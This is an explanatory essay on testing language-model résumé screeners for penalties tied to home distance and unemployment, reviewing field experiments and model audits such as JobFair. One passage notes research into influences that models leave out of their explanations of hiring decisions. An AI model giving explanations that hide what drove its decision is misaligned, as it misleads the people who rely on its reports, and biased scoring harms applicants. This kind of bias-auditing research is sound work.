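*JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which includes a small test of home distance and employment status, proposes a different way to separate the two explanations. Under the formula, a gap that comes from group averages should change as the résumé gets longer and gives more information about the applicant, while a gap that comes from taste should stay the same. The paper calls the first kind of gap "statistical bias", meaning statistical discrimination, which is a narrower idea than a systematic shift.

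They took 300 real résumés from healthcare, finance and construction and removed names and other signs of gender. They then made three versions of each, labelled male, labelled female and unlabelled. Ten models, the newest from mid-2024, scored each version from 0 to 10, and the researchers ranked the three versions by score. To vary the amount of information, they repeated the test with random selections of about 10%, 40% and 60% of each résumé's passages. They then fitted the equation

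*D* = *α* + *β* log(*I*),

where *D* is the male version's rank minus the female version's, and *I* is the number of words. Rank 1 is the best, so a positive *D* means that the model preferred the female version. They took a *β* different from zero as evidence of statistical discrimination, and *α* as the amount of taste-based bias.

Seven of the ten models ranked female versions of résumés significantly higher in at least one industry. The gap changed significantly with résumé length for only two models, Llama3-8b-Instruct and Claude 3 Sonnet, so Wang and colleagues classed the other models' gender gaps as taste-based. They then varied home distance ("close" or "not close") and employment in the past year, using only GPT-4o. They reported "obvious" statistical bias for both attributes, but published only a chart of the rank gaps, with no estimate of *β* for either.

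This was an ingenious use of the theory, but a gap can change with length for reasons unrelated to group averages. A six-word line about distance makes up a tenth of a 60-word résumé and a hundredth of a 600-word one. The longer text may dilute the line's effect, which would make a fixed penalty for distance look like statistical discrimination. Adding irrelevant text to the short résumés would help test this. If it shrank the gap as much as real information did, dilution would be the better explanation.

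The prompt makes the problem worse because it asked the models to rate "the sufficiency of the information" about the applicant. A résumé fragment scores badly on that question regardless of the applicant, and one extra line may count for more when there is little else to read. The full résumés averaged around 8 out of 10 with most models, so a ceiling effect may also have narrowed the gaps between their scores.

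The test also applies more narrowly than the simple formula suggests. Bohren and colleagues show that extra information can separate tastes from beliefs if it is more of the same kind, such as five customer reviews instead of one. But restoring passages of a résumé adds a mix of schooling, jobs and skills, and an evaluator may consider schooling more informative for one group and experience more informative for the other. In that case, the test can't identify whether tastes or beliefs caused the difference.

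A gap that comes from beliefs also doesn't have to shrink when an employer gets more information. Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2025) show in *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* that the gap can widen if the beliefs are wrong. Suppose 90% of both nearby and distant applicants can do the job, but an employer believes that only 10% of nearby applicants and 1% of distant ones can. His estimates start 9 percentage points apart. If he then sees the results of a test that classifies 90% of people correctly, his average estimates rise to about 41% and 7%, a gap of 34 points, because a good result raises his estimate by more points for a nearby applicant than for a distant one. The gap would close only with nearly complete information.

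Some of the classifications in *JobFair* are doubtful for simpler reasons. For Llama3-8b-Instruct, *α* is −0.165 and *β* is 0.0383, and Wang and colleagues interpret the negative *α* as a taste-based bias against women. But *α* is the fitted gap for a one-word résumé, where log(*I*) is zero. Above about 74 words the fitted gap favours women, and the model ranked the female versions of the full résumés higher in all three industries. GPT-4o's gender gap changed with résumé length about as steeply as Claude 3 Sonnet's, though in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues classified it as taste-based only because its p-value, the probability of a slope that large arising by chance, was 0.0012, above the threshold of 0.0005.

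"Taste" may also be the wrong word for what a model does. Becker's employer dislikes dealing with certain people, but a screening model never works alongside the applicants it scores. A constant gap shows only that the label affects the output no matter how much other information the résumé contains. The cause probably lies in training. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) compared ten pairs of models before and after the training stage that adapts them to human norms and preferences. This stage made the advantage of female candidates about five times as large and the penalty for disabled candidates about two and a half times as large.

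The same comparison showed a pattern that resembles statistical discrimination. When a résumé listed no work experience, the later training lowered the odds of selection for female, Black and disabled candidates by roughly another 5 to 7%. Wang, Shen and Thaler note that this behaviour could be rational inference or harmful bias, because they do not know whether the models' assumptions about these groups are accurate.

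### A cost of the commute or a clue about the applicant

The reasons Phillips suggests for preferring nearby applicants are of two kinds. A long commute may make the dispatcher late or lead her to leave for a job closer to home. A failure to find work near home is instead evidence about her ability, which would stay the same even if the company ended the lateness by moving its office to her street.

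Unemployment can also make an applicant less able to do the job, or be a sign of an earlier problem. Her software skills might have become rusty during her year away, or she might have been dismissed for poor work before it. Passing a software test last month would address the concern about her skills, but it would be weaker evidence about why she left.

Experiments can sometimes tell these assumptions apart. If the researcher makes the dispatcher's job fully remote and the seven-point penalty remains, commuting time is a poor explanation for it. Even if distant dispatchers are late more often, their lateness may not justify the whole penalty. Aigner and Cain warn that anyone can explain discrimination away by attaching a cost to some characteristic of the group. If lateness justified a 2-point deduction and the model deducted 7, it would account for less than a third of the penalty.

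### From "it predicts performance" to "it is fair"

An employer could defend the seven-point penalty with the following argument:

1. Distant dispatchers perform worse on average than nearby ones.
2. Distance still predicts performance once the employer has taken account of everything else in the application.
3. The penalty matches the size of the remaining difference.
4. An employer may fairly use any fact that improves the prediction of performance.
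5. Therefore the penalty is fair.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. Premises 1 to 3 are factual claims, and résumé pairs measure only the size of the penalty, not the difference in performance it should match. Premise 2 can be false even when premise 1 is true, for example, if distant applicants do worse only because they have less experience, which the model has already counted against them. Premise 3 is false whenever the penalty reflects a mistaken average.

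Premise 4 is a moral claim, separate from whether the law lets an employer consider residence or unemployment. The economists Francine Blau and Carol Jusenius, whom Aigner and Cain criticise, held that treating a person as if she had her group's average characteristics is discrimination even when the average is correct. For example, a dispatcher who lives far away and has never been late loses points because other people who live far away were late. Aigner and Cain answer that any rule based on limited information does this to someone, and that a rule which is right on average does not discriminate against the group. That is a fair defence of how the rule treats distant applicants as a group, but it gives the punctual applicant no reason to accept her lower score.

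Another objection to premise 4 is that distance can be a proxy for other facts about an applicant. In a segregated city, how far people live from an office may correlate strongly with their race and income. A rule that deducts points for distance could then penalize mainly Black or poor applicants without mentioning race or poverty. An employer who agreed never to consider race would still get some of the same results.

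Defenders of the penalty can reply that almost every useful fact on a résumé is partly a proxy. Academic degrees and years of experience also vary with race and class, and an employer who had to ignore every such fact would have little left to judge. Distance might also predict lateness equally well among applicants of the same race and income, in which case it would be more than a proxy for race and income.

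The reply succeeds against the view that using any proxy is unfair. But an employer who uses it must show that distance does predict performance within those groups, and the unequal burden remains. Premise 4 is therefore too broad. A more defensible version would let an employer use a predictive fact only when no equally good information would place less of a burden on the people it affects. The heating company may well be able to get such information by asking a previous employer how often the applicant was late for early shifts. That information would be about her in particular, and the more reliable it was, the less the company's estimate of her performance would depend on the average for everyone who lives 25 miles away.

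## Home distance

Employers hold a long commute against applicants, at least for low-wage jobs. The most detailed evidence comes from Washington, DC, where a team led by Phillips sent 2,260 fictitious résumés to 565 real vacancies between May and August 2014. The jobs required no more than a high-school education. The typical applicant was 41, had eight years of experience and had been unemployed for three months. Each employer received four applications with addresses in different parts of the city.

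### Separating distance from neighbourhood

Washington's low-wage jobs cluster in the centre, while its poorest neighbourhoods lie to the southeast, across the Anacostia River, where there are few employers. Across the city's census tracts, the share of residents with low earnings has a correlation of 0.70 with distance from low-wage jobs. Distant addresses were therefore usually in poor neighbourhoods, so swapping addresses at random would not have shown whether employers cared about distance or neighbourhood poverty.

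Phillips therefore used four kinds of address: near and affluent, near and poor, far and affluent, and far and poor. For each job, an algorithm first picked a poor address close to the employer, then an affluent address at the same distance, to within 0.15 miles, and an equally poor address at least two miles further out. The far, affluent address was meant to match the far, poor one on distance and the near, affluent one on affluence. Few places did both, so the algorithm picked the best compromise. The measure of affluence combined a neighbourhood's median income, its share of White residents and its share of graduates, weighted by how strongly employers had responded to each in Bertrand and Mullainathan's data.

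The near addresses were 3.0 miles from the job on average, and the far ones were 2.6 miles further away. The extra distance is a short drive but can be a long bus ride. At rush hour, the bus trip downtown took 32 minutes from the most common near, poor address and 77 minutes, with a change of bus, from the most common far, poor address.

The callback rates were:

| | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Affluent neighbourhood | 20.7% | 17.7% |
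| Poor neighbourhood | 19.5% | 17.0% |

Living further from the job lowered applicants' callback rate by 3.0 percentage points in affluent neighbourhoods and 2.5 in poor ones. The average drop was 2.7 points, or 14% of callbacks. Applicants from poor neighbourhoods had a callback rate 1.2 points lower than those from affluent ones when they lived near the job, and 0.7 points lower when they lived far from it. The average difference of 1.0 point could easily be due to chance.

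Phillips also estimated that each extra mile reduced the callback rate by 1.1 percentage points. He used only the differences in distance that came from randomly assigning applicants near or far addresses, a technique called instrumental variables, because employers at the edge of the city are far from almost every address and may call back fewer people for other reasons. In the same experiment, stereotypically Black names reduced the rate by 6.0 points, about as much as living 5 to 6 miles further away.

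The distance and name penalties can also add up. The average Black resident of Washington lives 0.9 miles further from low-wage jobs than the average White resident. At 1.1 percentage points per mile, Black applicants would receive about one fewer callback per hundred applications, even if employers never looked at their names.

These estimates are not very precise. The standard error of the 2.7-point penalty is 1.3 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 5.2. The interval for the effect of living in a poor neighbourhood runs from a loss of about 3.5 points to a gain of 1.5. Phillips found no detectable effect of affluence, but his data are compatible with an effect as large as that of distance.

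The matching was also imperfect. Among the affluent addresses, the near ones were in neighbourhoods that were 60% White on average and the far ones in neighbourhoods that were 31% White, so part of the apparent distance penalty might have been a reaction to race. To check, Phillips compared each address only with itself, since the same address could be near one employer and far from another. This removes the effect of everything fixed about the neighbourhood, including unmeasured features. The penalty rose to 7.4 points. Some of the rise occurred because distance mattered more anyway among the 987 applications that allowed this comparison, but the result makes it unlikely that neighbourhood differences produced the original penalty.

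Distance can also explain most of what earlier researchers had taken for an effect of neighbourhood. By Phillips's reckoning, doubling a neighbourhood's median income raises callbacks by 0.6 points if distance stays the same. But in Washington, a neighbourhood with twice the income is also 1.08 miles closer to the jobs, so a plain address swap would show

0.6 + (−1.1) × (−1.08) = 1.8 points.

Two-thirds of this total comes from distance. It equals Bertrand and Mullainathan's estimate for Boston and Chicago, though the exact match is partly luck. In Chicago, the correlation between low earnings and distance from jobs is only 0.27, so distance may have contributed less there.

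### Why employers mind

The callback penalty for living far away was about the same for applicants from poor and affluent neighbourhoods, although the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference. This is some evidence that employers weren't wondering why distant applicants couldn't find work closer to home, because they should then have been most suspicious of people from affluent neighbourhoods with plenty of jobs.

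In an earlier draft, Phillips compared stronger and weaker applicants. Employers who fear that a distant worker will soon leave for a better job should worry most about strong applicants, who have more alternatives. Employers who fear lateness and tiredness should worry most about weak applicants, who are already closer to not being worth hiring. Distance lowered both groups' callback rates by a similar number of percentage points. Weak applicants got fewer callbacks to begin with, so they lost a larger share of them, which fits the fear of lateness and tiredness somewhat better.

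However, the draft also reported that employers responded more to straight-line distance than to travel time by public transport. That is odd if they were worried about late buses, unless they knew only roughly how long the journey took. In the later version, Phillips found that the data were not enough to separate the effects of the two measures. When travel time was considered alone, each extra ten minutes lowered callbacks by 3 points.

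### Results from other cities

Field experiments elsewhere also find a penalty for distance, but their results differ on where it starts and whether the neighbourhood matters too. Carlsson, Reshid and Rooth (2018), in *Neighborhood Signaling Effects, Commuting Time, and Employment*, analysed 2,790 applications to employers in Stockholm and Gothenburg. They gave each applicant an address in either a deprived or an affluent area and, where they could, looked up the commuting time by public transport. Employers called back 26% of applicants with commutes of up to an hour, 28% of those with commutes of 61 to 90 minutes, and 19% of those with longer commutes. After adjustment for other differences between the applications, the callback rate was about 12 percentage points lower for the longest commutes than for the shortest.

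That gap rests on 97 applications with journeys of more than 90 minutes. Carlsson and colleagues randomised the applicant's address, but the journey also depended on where the employer was. Employers in hard-to-reach places may call back fewer applicants, wherever those applicants live. Phillips guarded against this problem, so his evidence for a causal effect is stronger.

They found that a deprived address made almost no difference for applicants with Swedish names but reduced callbacks by 42% for men with Middle Eastern names. Journey times can't explain this, because the deprived areas were on average five minutes closer to the jobs. An experiment that used only Swedish names would have missed the effect. A screening model could behave in the same way, so any test that uses real addresses should vary the name too.

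In a larger Swedish experiment, reported in *Do employers avoid hiring workers from poor neighborhoods?*, Carlsson and Eriksson (2023) sent more than 4,000 résumés with randomly assigned locations. Longer commutes made employers less likely to contact the applicant, but the neighbourhood's social and economic status did not appear to matter.

In *Do Firms Redline Workers?* (2019), Díaz and Salas used sets of three résumés in Bogotá. Two applicants lived equally far from the job, one in a low-crime neighbourhood and one in a high-crime neighbourhood. The third lived further away in a low-crime neighbourhood. Living an hour from the job reduced callbacks by 32%, and the researchers found no evidence that employers responded to the neighbourhood's reputation. The size of this effect may depend on the analysis. In discussant's slides of the same title, Maffioli summarised the findings as "very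 limited residential discrimination", with penalties of 9% to 12% for women who applied to employers in high-crime areas.

L'Horty and Bunel reported on 2,988 applications for waiter and cook jobs in the Paris region. Distance and neighbourhood both mattered, and distance worsened the effect of a disreputable neighbourhood. Phillips found no such interaction in Washington.

Distance therefore counts against applicants in all of these cities, but researchers can't expect a language model to show the same drop of 1.1 points per mile. In Washington, callbacks fell steadily from the first mile or two out to about seven miles, while in Sweden they changed little until the journey passed an hour and a half.

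### An address abroad is not a long commute

Arcuschin and colleagues report a much larger effect of location on language models. They had models decide whether to interview candidates for a software engineering job, and edited the résumés so that the candidate's address was either in the job's city or in a distant country. A local address raised the acceptance rate by 20 percentage points, compared with about 3 to 5 points for the gender and race effects they highlight in the same task. They excluded the location effect from their main results because they were looking for influences that models leave out of their explanations, and the models had mentioned this one.

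The 20 points cannot be read as a penalty for commuting, because a candidate on another continent would have to move or work remotely. She may need a work permit and a visa, which cost the employer money and delay the start date. She might also change her mind about moving, or have few working hours in common with her colleagues if she works remotely. A foreign address may also suggest a nationality. In Phillips's experiment, every applicant lived within the city limits of Washington, so none of these factors differed between the near and far versions.

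A researcher could find out which of them matters by changing one at a time. For the dispatcher at the heating company, the versions might be:

1. lives 2 miles from the office;
2. lives 25 miles from the office;
3. lives in another city in the same country and will move before the start date;
4. lives abroad, has the right to work and will move before the start date;
5. lives abroad, needs a work permit and will move before the start date.

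The difference between versions 1 and 2 is the effect of the commute, and the difference between 4 and 5 is the effect of the permit. If most of the 20 points came from the permit, the model might not penalize long commutes at all.

The test of GPT-4o in *JobFair* doesn't provide a rate per mile either, because Wang and colleagues described applicants only as living "close" or "not close". "Not close" could mean the next suburb to one model and the next state to another. A test that states miles or minutes avoids this ambiguity.

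### Miles, minutes or an address

In Phillips's data, straight-line distance and travel time by public transport had a correlation of 0.62, so one predicts the other only roughly. A researcher can state both and vary them separately, for example by comparing two dispatchers who both live 6 miles away, one with a 25-minute commute and the other with a 75-minute commute. If the score falls as travel time rises, whatever the distance, the model is probably reacting to the commute. If the score falls as distance rises even when travel time stays the same, tiredness and lateness are less convincing explanations.

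Testing only two home distances can't show how the penalty changes between them. If the dispatcher's score falls seven points when her home moves from 2 to 25 miles away, the average penalty is 0.3 points per mile. But the model might deduct nothing up to 20 miles and all seven points after that, much as Swedish employers seemed to ignore commutes below a threshold. Testing 2, 10, 25 and 50 miles would distinguish a steady penalty from a threshold. These score changes also can't be compared with Phillips's figures, which are changes in the percentage of applicants who got a callback.

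Some screening systems receive only an address, so the manipulation check has to show that the model can locate it. Carlsson and colleagues reasoned that employers who didn't recognise a street could look it up online, but a model without access to maps has to rely on what it learned in training. Phillips used addresses on main streets because a survey found that people could identify the character of those areas more accurately. Main streets seem a sensible choice for models too, since they probably appear more often in the training data.

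An address test also has to separate distance from neighbourhood. A researcher can copy Phillips's four kinds of address, but with a model there is an easier way, which is to move the office. Suppose the heating company has a north office and a south office 25 miles apart. The researcher writes one application with a home near the north office and another with a home near the south office, and submits each for a job at each office. The invented average scores are:

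| | Job at north office | Job at south office |
|---|---|---|
| Home near north office | 83 | 77 |
| Home near south office | 75 | 77 |

The two far combinations average (77 + 75) ÷ 2 = 76 and the two near ones average (83 + 77) ÷ 2 = 80, so the effect of distance is −4. Testing only one office would give the wrong effect, because the distant applicant scored eight points lower at the north office and no lower at the south office.

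The calculation works because each home and each office appears in one near pairing and one far pairing. In these numbers, the model adds four points for the northern neighbourhood to one near score and one far score, so they cancel. Any points it generally adds for one office cancel in the same way. The method can still fail if the model scores a particular pairing higher for a reason other than distance, such as a wealthy applicant being matched with an office in a wealthy area. Repeating the test with several pairs of places makes one such pairing less likely to decide the result.

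### Remote work, cars and relocation

Researchers can measure how much of a distance penalty depends on the commute by testing each distance with two versions of the job description, one in which the dispatcher works in the office and one in which the dispatcher works entirely from home. Suppose the distant applicant loses seven points for the office job and three for the remote one. Then four of the seven points depend on having to come in, and the other three need a different explanation. They could come from the neighbourhood, if the application gives an address, or from a general assumption that employees should live nearby.

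The line about remote work belongs in the job description, not among the applicant's preferences. A model may penalise someone for asking to work from home, and the experiment would then measure that penalty along with any effect of distance.

Access to a car affects how difficult a commute is. L'Horty and Bunel's applicants all stated that they had a driving licence and the use of a vehicle, so the researchers could measure distance by driving time. If the dispatcher's application doesn't mention a car, the model may treat the commute as a 25-mile drive or as a trip on three buses. Giving both applicants a car removes some of this uncertainty, and comparing those results with a version in which neither has one would show whether the model penalizes distance because of unreliable transport. The line about the car must appear at both distances, because mentioning it only for the distant applicant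 might hide part of the distance penalty and may also suggest that she has a higher income.

A promise to relocate is harder to balance across distances, because it makes no sense from someone who already lives 2 miles away. A cleaner test compares two distant applicants, one who says she will move near the office before her start date and one who says nothing about moving. If the promise restores most of the points lost to distance, the penalty was probably for the commute. If it restores none, the model may be treating the current address as evidence about the applicant, or it may be giving the promise no weight.

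### A penalty added outside the model

Some hiring systems use a fixed rule to lower an applicant's score for distance, regardless of how a language model evaluates the address. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2025) describes a matching tool at a recruitment company. The tool extracts features from the candidate's CV and the job description, then compares them by similarity of meaning and by fixed rules. It multiplies a weighted sum of the two results by a factor that depends on how far the candidate lives from the employer. Recruiters receive a ranked list of the top candidates, without the scores.

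A multiplier takes more points from stronger applicants, while a fixed deduction takes the same number from everyone. Suppose the multiplier is 1 for nearby applicants and 0.9 for distant ones. A distant applicant with 80 points loses 8 and ties with a nearby applicant who has 72, while a distant applicant with 50 points loses 5.

This can produce a misleading interaction in an experiment that crosses distance with employment status. If being out of work reduces a score from 80 to 70 before the multiplier, an unemployed applicant loses 10 points near the office but only 9 far from it, since 72 − 63 = 9. The researcher might conclude that the tool is more forgiving of unemployment in distant applicants, when it has applied the same 10% reduction to everyone. Taking logarithms solves the problem, because

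log(multiplier × score) = log(multiplier) + log(score),

which makes the effect of distance the same for every applicant. A simpler check is to divide each far score by its near partner. If the answer is always about 0.9, the system probably uses a multiplier.

Because the distance rule is separate from the part of the system that compares meanings, a researcher who tested only that part might find no effect of distance and wrongly conclude that the whole tool ignores it. Testing the complete system would reveal the penalty but not its source. If a company added such a multiplier to a language model that already marked down distant applicants, distance would count twice.

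Brännström and colleagues relied on interviews with two recruiters and one developer. They had no data on which candidates the tool had ranked lower, so they could identify how location might disadvantage people, but not how many it had harmed. They noted that the rule favours people in metropolitan and industrial regions, and that it could have effects like redlining (the exclusion of whole neighbourhoods) where neighbourhoods are divided along social or economic lines. They advised the company to remove the rule, adapt it to the type of vacancy and location, or test it by simulation. Adapting it seems the most reasonable option if the company can show that distance matters for some jobs.

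Some laws restrict the use of location in hiring. Under a 2024 amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, from January 2026 employers who use AI in hiring may not use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes such as race. The French Labour Code has prohibited hiring discrimination based on place of residence since 2014. A test that included only the mileage would be inadequate for an employer covered by either law, because a model could score applicants 5 and 25 miles away equally and still lower an applicant's score for the neighbourhood in her address.

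## Employment status

Long unemployment usually counts against applicants, but results from field experiments on employers differ on whether and when the penalty begins. One experiment found a steep fall in callbacks within eight months, another found no fall before nine months, and a third found no fall at all. Applicants who have just lost a job sometimes get more callbacks than applicants who still have one. "Employment status" can also refer to several facts, and a researcher testing a screening model has to decide which to change.

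### Four edits that are easy to confuse

The dispatcher applies on 1 December 2026. Each of these edits tells an employer something different about her:

| Edit | Example | What a reader might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Out of work now | Her last job ended in November 2026 | She can start at once, or her employer may have dismissed her |
| Out of work for the past year | Her last job ended in December 2025 | Her skills may be rusty, or other employers may have turned her down |
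| Earlier gap, since closed | She had no job in 2021 but has worked since January 2022 | Something interrupted her career, but a later employer hired her |
| Gap with a stated reason | She left in December 2025 to care for her father | Her work was probably not the problem, but she may need time off again |

Comparing "in work now" with "out of work for twelve months" combines the first two edits, because it changes both whether the applicant has a job and how long she has been without one. Adding a version in which she has been out of work for one month separates them. If the model scored her 82 when in work, 83 after one month out and 77 after twelve, it would be penalising the length of unemployment rather than unemployment itself.

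Most real applicants who are out of work don't explain the gap on their résumés. Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo (2013) collected about 1,200 real résumés from job boards for *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions*. Among people out of work, about 75% gave the month and year they last worked, and about 95% did not explain the gap. An unexplained gap is therefore the realistic version to test first.

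### How employers respond to a current spell

Kroft and his co-authors sent 12,054 invented résumés to 3,040 vacancies in the 100 largest American metropolitan areas between August 2011 and July 2012. The jobs were in sales, customer service and office administration, and the typical applicant was 27 with five years of experience. About a quarter of the résumés listed a current job. The rest showed 1 to 36 months out of work, with every length equally likely. The researchers counted only explicit requests for an interview, which 4.7% of the résumés received.

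The callback rate fell from roughly 7% after one month out of work to 4% after eight months, a drop of about 45%. It then stayed almost flat for periods out of work of up to three years.

Employed applicants had a callback rate 1.6 percentage points lower than applicants who had been unemployed for up to six months. Applicants unemployed for seven to twelve months had a rate 3.2 points lower than the recently unemployed, but only 1.6 points lower than the employed. The size of the unemployment penalty therefore depends on which group is used as the baseline, and the same may be true when researchers compare résumé versions in a language model experiment.

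As with the dispatcher's résumé, a longer spell of unemployment meant less experience. This probably explains little of the result, because the callback rate hardly changed after the eighth month even though experience continued to fall.

Kroft and colleagues also found that the decline was steeper in cities with low unemployment. They take this as a sign that employers see a long spell as evidence that other employers have rejected the applicant. Someone who has searched for eight months has probably had interviews and failed them if jobs are plentiful, but may never have had a chance if jobs are scarce. If employers were worried only about fading skills, the local job market should have made little difference. A researcher could test whether a screening model makes the same inference by stating in both versions of an application that the town's largest employer closed last year. If the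 penalty for the gap shrank, that would suggest the model had been treating the gap as evidence of rejection.

*Do Employers Use Unemployment as a Sorting Criterion When Hiring?* (Eriksson and Rooth, 2014) compared current and past spells of unemployment in Sweden. Employers penalised current spells of nine months or more, but not short ones. Long past spells made no difference, which the researchers think suggests that later work experience cancels the bad signal. According to Kroft and colleagues, the experiment involved 8,466 applications to 3,786 employers, and the penalty appeared in low- and medium-skill jobs.

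The Swedish result is the best reason to separate earlier gaps from current ones. A model that rated the dispatcher lower for a year out of work in 2021, though she has worked ever since, would penalize past unemployment more than these employers did. The finding also makes the earlier gap a useful comparison for the current one, since both résumés include a year without work and differ only in whether that year is over.

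Farber, Silverman and von Wachter (2015), in *Factors Determining Callbacks to Job Applications by the Unemployed*, found no relationship between the length of unemployment and callbacks. Their applicants were experienced, college-educated women applying for administrative jobs. However, taking a lower-level "interim" job while looking for a better one did reduce callbacks.

A larger team that included all three researchers returned to the question in 2017 with the experiment described earlier. Farber and colleagues sent 8,488 résumés to 2,122 vacancies in eight cities. The callback rate was 11.0% for spells of 0 weeks, 11.8% for 4 weeks, 12.3% for 12 weeks, 11.9% for 24 weeks and 9.1% for 52 weeks. Their introduction gives 11.6% for 24 weeks, but the detailed results give 11.9%. The drop at 52 weeks also appeared within individual vacancies. Where an employer called back only some of the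 four applicants, applicants with a 52-week spell got a callback 33% of the time, against 42% to 45% for those with shorter spells.

These averages include applicants who had jobs, since about two-thirds of the résumés listed an interim job that began in the month of the application, after the spell of unemployment. Applicants without an interim job had a callback rate of 12.6%, compared with 10.8% for those with one similar to their earlier work and 10.2% for those working in a shop or restaurant. This difference appeared only when the vacancy was for a relatively skilled job. Farber and colleagues suggest that employers may expect someone with a job to be harder or more expensive to recruit.

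So closing a gap does not always help. The Swedish applicants' unemployment had ended long before they applied, while the American applicants had held their new jobs for less than a month. A job that began in either January 2022 or November 2026 would close the dispatcher's gap, but a model might treat the two very differently.

### Why the experiments disagree

Farber and colleagues had already checked whether their first results differed from Kroft's because the two experiments defined callbacks differently or covered different jobs, cities and levels of education. None of these explained the difference. Age was still a possible explanation, because Kroft's applicants were mostly in their twenties and Farber's were between 35 and 58. The 2017 experiment therefore used applicants aged 22 to 61, and the effect of unemployment hardly varied with age.

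Differences in the job market don't explain the conflicting results either. Unemployment averaged 9.4% across Kroft's sample but less than 5% in the cities of the 2017 experiment. Kroft's team found that callbacks declined most steeply where unemployment was low, so the 2017 callbacks should have fallen especially fast, but they did not fall at all in the first 24 weeks.

Chance is also unlikely to explain the whole difference. If the 2017 callback rate had fallen by the same proportion as Kroft's, it would have dropped from 11.8% at 4 weeks to about 8% at 24 weeks. The actual rate was 11.9%, with a standard error of 1.1 points.

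One remaining possibility is that the employers differed in how selective they were. In the 2015 study, Farber and colleagues found that employers who called back more applicants responded less to differences between applicants. Employers asked 8.2% of applicants to interview in 2017, compared with 4.7% in Kroft's experiment, so the 2017 employers may have cared less about any single fact. This is speculative, and the researchers say they cannot reconcile the findings.

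The experiments agree more about long spells of unemployment. Three of the four found a penalty for people who had been out of work for about a year. Testing a screening model at 1, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 24 months of unemployment, rather than only at 12, would show whether the score falls early, late or not at all.

### Fewer callbacks need not mean as many fewer jobs

None of these researchers observed who got hired. In a 2016 analysis that Farber and colleagues cite, the economists Jarosch and Pilossoph argue that a fall in callbacks need not produce an equally large fall in jobs, because the lost interviews may be the ones least likely to have led to an offer.

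Suppose 100 employers would interview the dispatcher if she had just lost her job, but only 60 would after she had been out of work for eight months. If the 40 she loses are the choosiest, perhaps only 2 of them would have offered her a job after meeting her, compared with 18 of the other 60. She would then lose 40% of her callbacks but only 10% of her offers (2 out of 20). If the 40 were no choosier than the rest, she would lose about 40% of her offers too.

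The argument is weaker when many employers use the same screening model. Selective and unselective employers would then reject her for the same reason, so she would lose some interviews that were quite likely to lead to a job. How much weaker the argument is depends on each employer's cut-off, because an employer that interviews most applicants may still interview her after the model lowers her score by a few points.

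### Stating a reason and removing the dates

Career advisers often tell applicants to explain a gap in employment. In *Reducing discrimination against job seekers with and without employment gaps*, Kristal, Nicks and colleagues tested this advice on 9,022 British employers, mostly between October 2019 and early March 2020. Each employer received one application from "Sarah Smith", who had nine years of experience in two jobs. The vacancies ranged from software engineering to warehouse work and social care.

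The application had four versions. In the first, Smith was still in her latest job. In the second, she had left it two and a half years earlier and gave no reason. The third had the same gap with the explanation "Left to become a full-time mother and look after my children." The fourth replaced the dates of each job with the number of years she had spent in it, which hid any gap.

Explaining the gap did not help. Compared with the version that listed years, callbacks were 4.9 percentage points lower for the unexplained gap and 5.0 points lower for the explained one. However, every version showed that Smith was a mother, through her work for a parent-teacher association and a line about moving with her family, so employers could easily guess the reason for an unexplained gap. Confirming that likely reason made no difference, but a reason employers would not have guessed, such as the closure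 of her firm, might still help.

Other evidence suggests that it matters which reason an applicant gives. Kristal and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Weisshaar, in which employed parents received about 1.8 times as many callbacks as parents who had been laid off, and about three times as many as parents who had left work to care for their children. A stated reason can therefore make a gap more damaging. For the dispatcher, "the company closed" and "left to care for my children" should be separate levels, because averaging them could hide a gain from one and a loss from the other.

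The résumé that listed years instead of dates had a callback rate 2.9 points higher than the one in which Smith was still employed. If listing years had helped only by hiding the gap, the two rates should have been about the same. The effect of the gap itself was less certain than the effect of the format. The unexplained gap lowered callbacks by about 2 points relative to continuous employment (4.9 − 2.9), with a standard error of about 1.4 points.

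The researchers attribute the effect to experience being more noticeable in the new format. In a follow-up with 761 online participants, people who saw an applicant's ten years of experience listed as a number of years recalled 9.4 years on average, while those who saw dates recalled 8.4. The first group also rated their likelihood of advancing her about 2 points higher on a 100-point scale. Another experiment found gains of similar size for applicants with 5 and 15 years of experience.

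Another possible reason for the 2.9 points is the cover letter, which changed along with the résumé. Only the version without a gap stated that Smith currently had a job. Given the American evidence that some employers prefer applicants who are out of work, that line may have reduced her callbacks. The online experiments used no cover letters, but their résumé with dates also showed continuous employment.

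A date range thus shows at least how long the applicant worked, when she stopped and whether she has a job now. A researcher can test which of these a model responds to by giving years of experience instead of dates. The dispatcher's line would become "Dispatcher, Harlow Heating, 5 years", and the researcher would compare its score with those of the two dated versions. If it matched the version with a current job, the penalty would depend on the visible end date. If it beat both, as in Britain, the format itself would have an effect. Comparing a gap shown in dates with continuous work shown in years would mix the effect of the gap with that of the format.

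### Parental leave in an early test of models

In *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023) ran one of the first tests of how language models treat a work gap on a résumé. The models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the design shows how easily an edit to a résumé can change more than employment status.

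In one study, researchers took 334 anonymous résumés from people in information technology, teaching and construction, and gave each résumé four names, suggesting a Black man, a Black woman, a White man and a White woman. To create an employment gap, they added a sentence saying that the applicant had spent the past two years on maternity or paternity leave, caring for two children until they could start nursery school. They then asked each model whether the résumé was appropriate for a job category, and told it to answer only "Yes" or "No".

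The main measure was the true positive rate, the share of résumés from a given occupation that the model accepted for that occupation. If a model accepted 80 of 100 teachers without a sentence about parental leave and 65 with it, the gap would be 15 percentage points. Whether a résumé fits an occupation has a clearer right answer than most hiring questions, since a teacher on parental leave is still a teacher. It is also easier to judge than whom to interview, so a model that passed this test might still rank the same teacher below her colleagues.

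The researchers checked whether each gap was statistically significant and whether it exceeded a threshold of 15%. In their charts, they set the threshold at 15% of the higher acceptance rate, which would be 12 percentage points if that rate were 80%. The threshold is a convention, and a smaller gap could still keep many people from getting an interview.

Anthropic's Claude was significantly less likely to accept women whose résumés included a sentence about maternity leave. In a wider test across 24 job categories, its acceptance rates with and without the sentence differed by more than 15 points in five categories. The difference was 44 points for automobile jobs and 1 point for accountants. For Google's Bard, the difference exceeded 15 points in one category, where it was 15.9 points.

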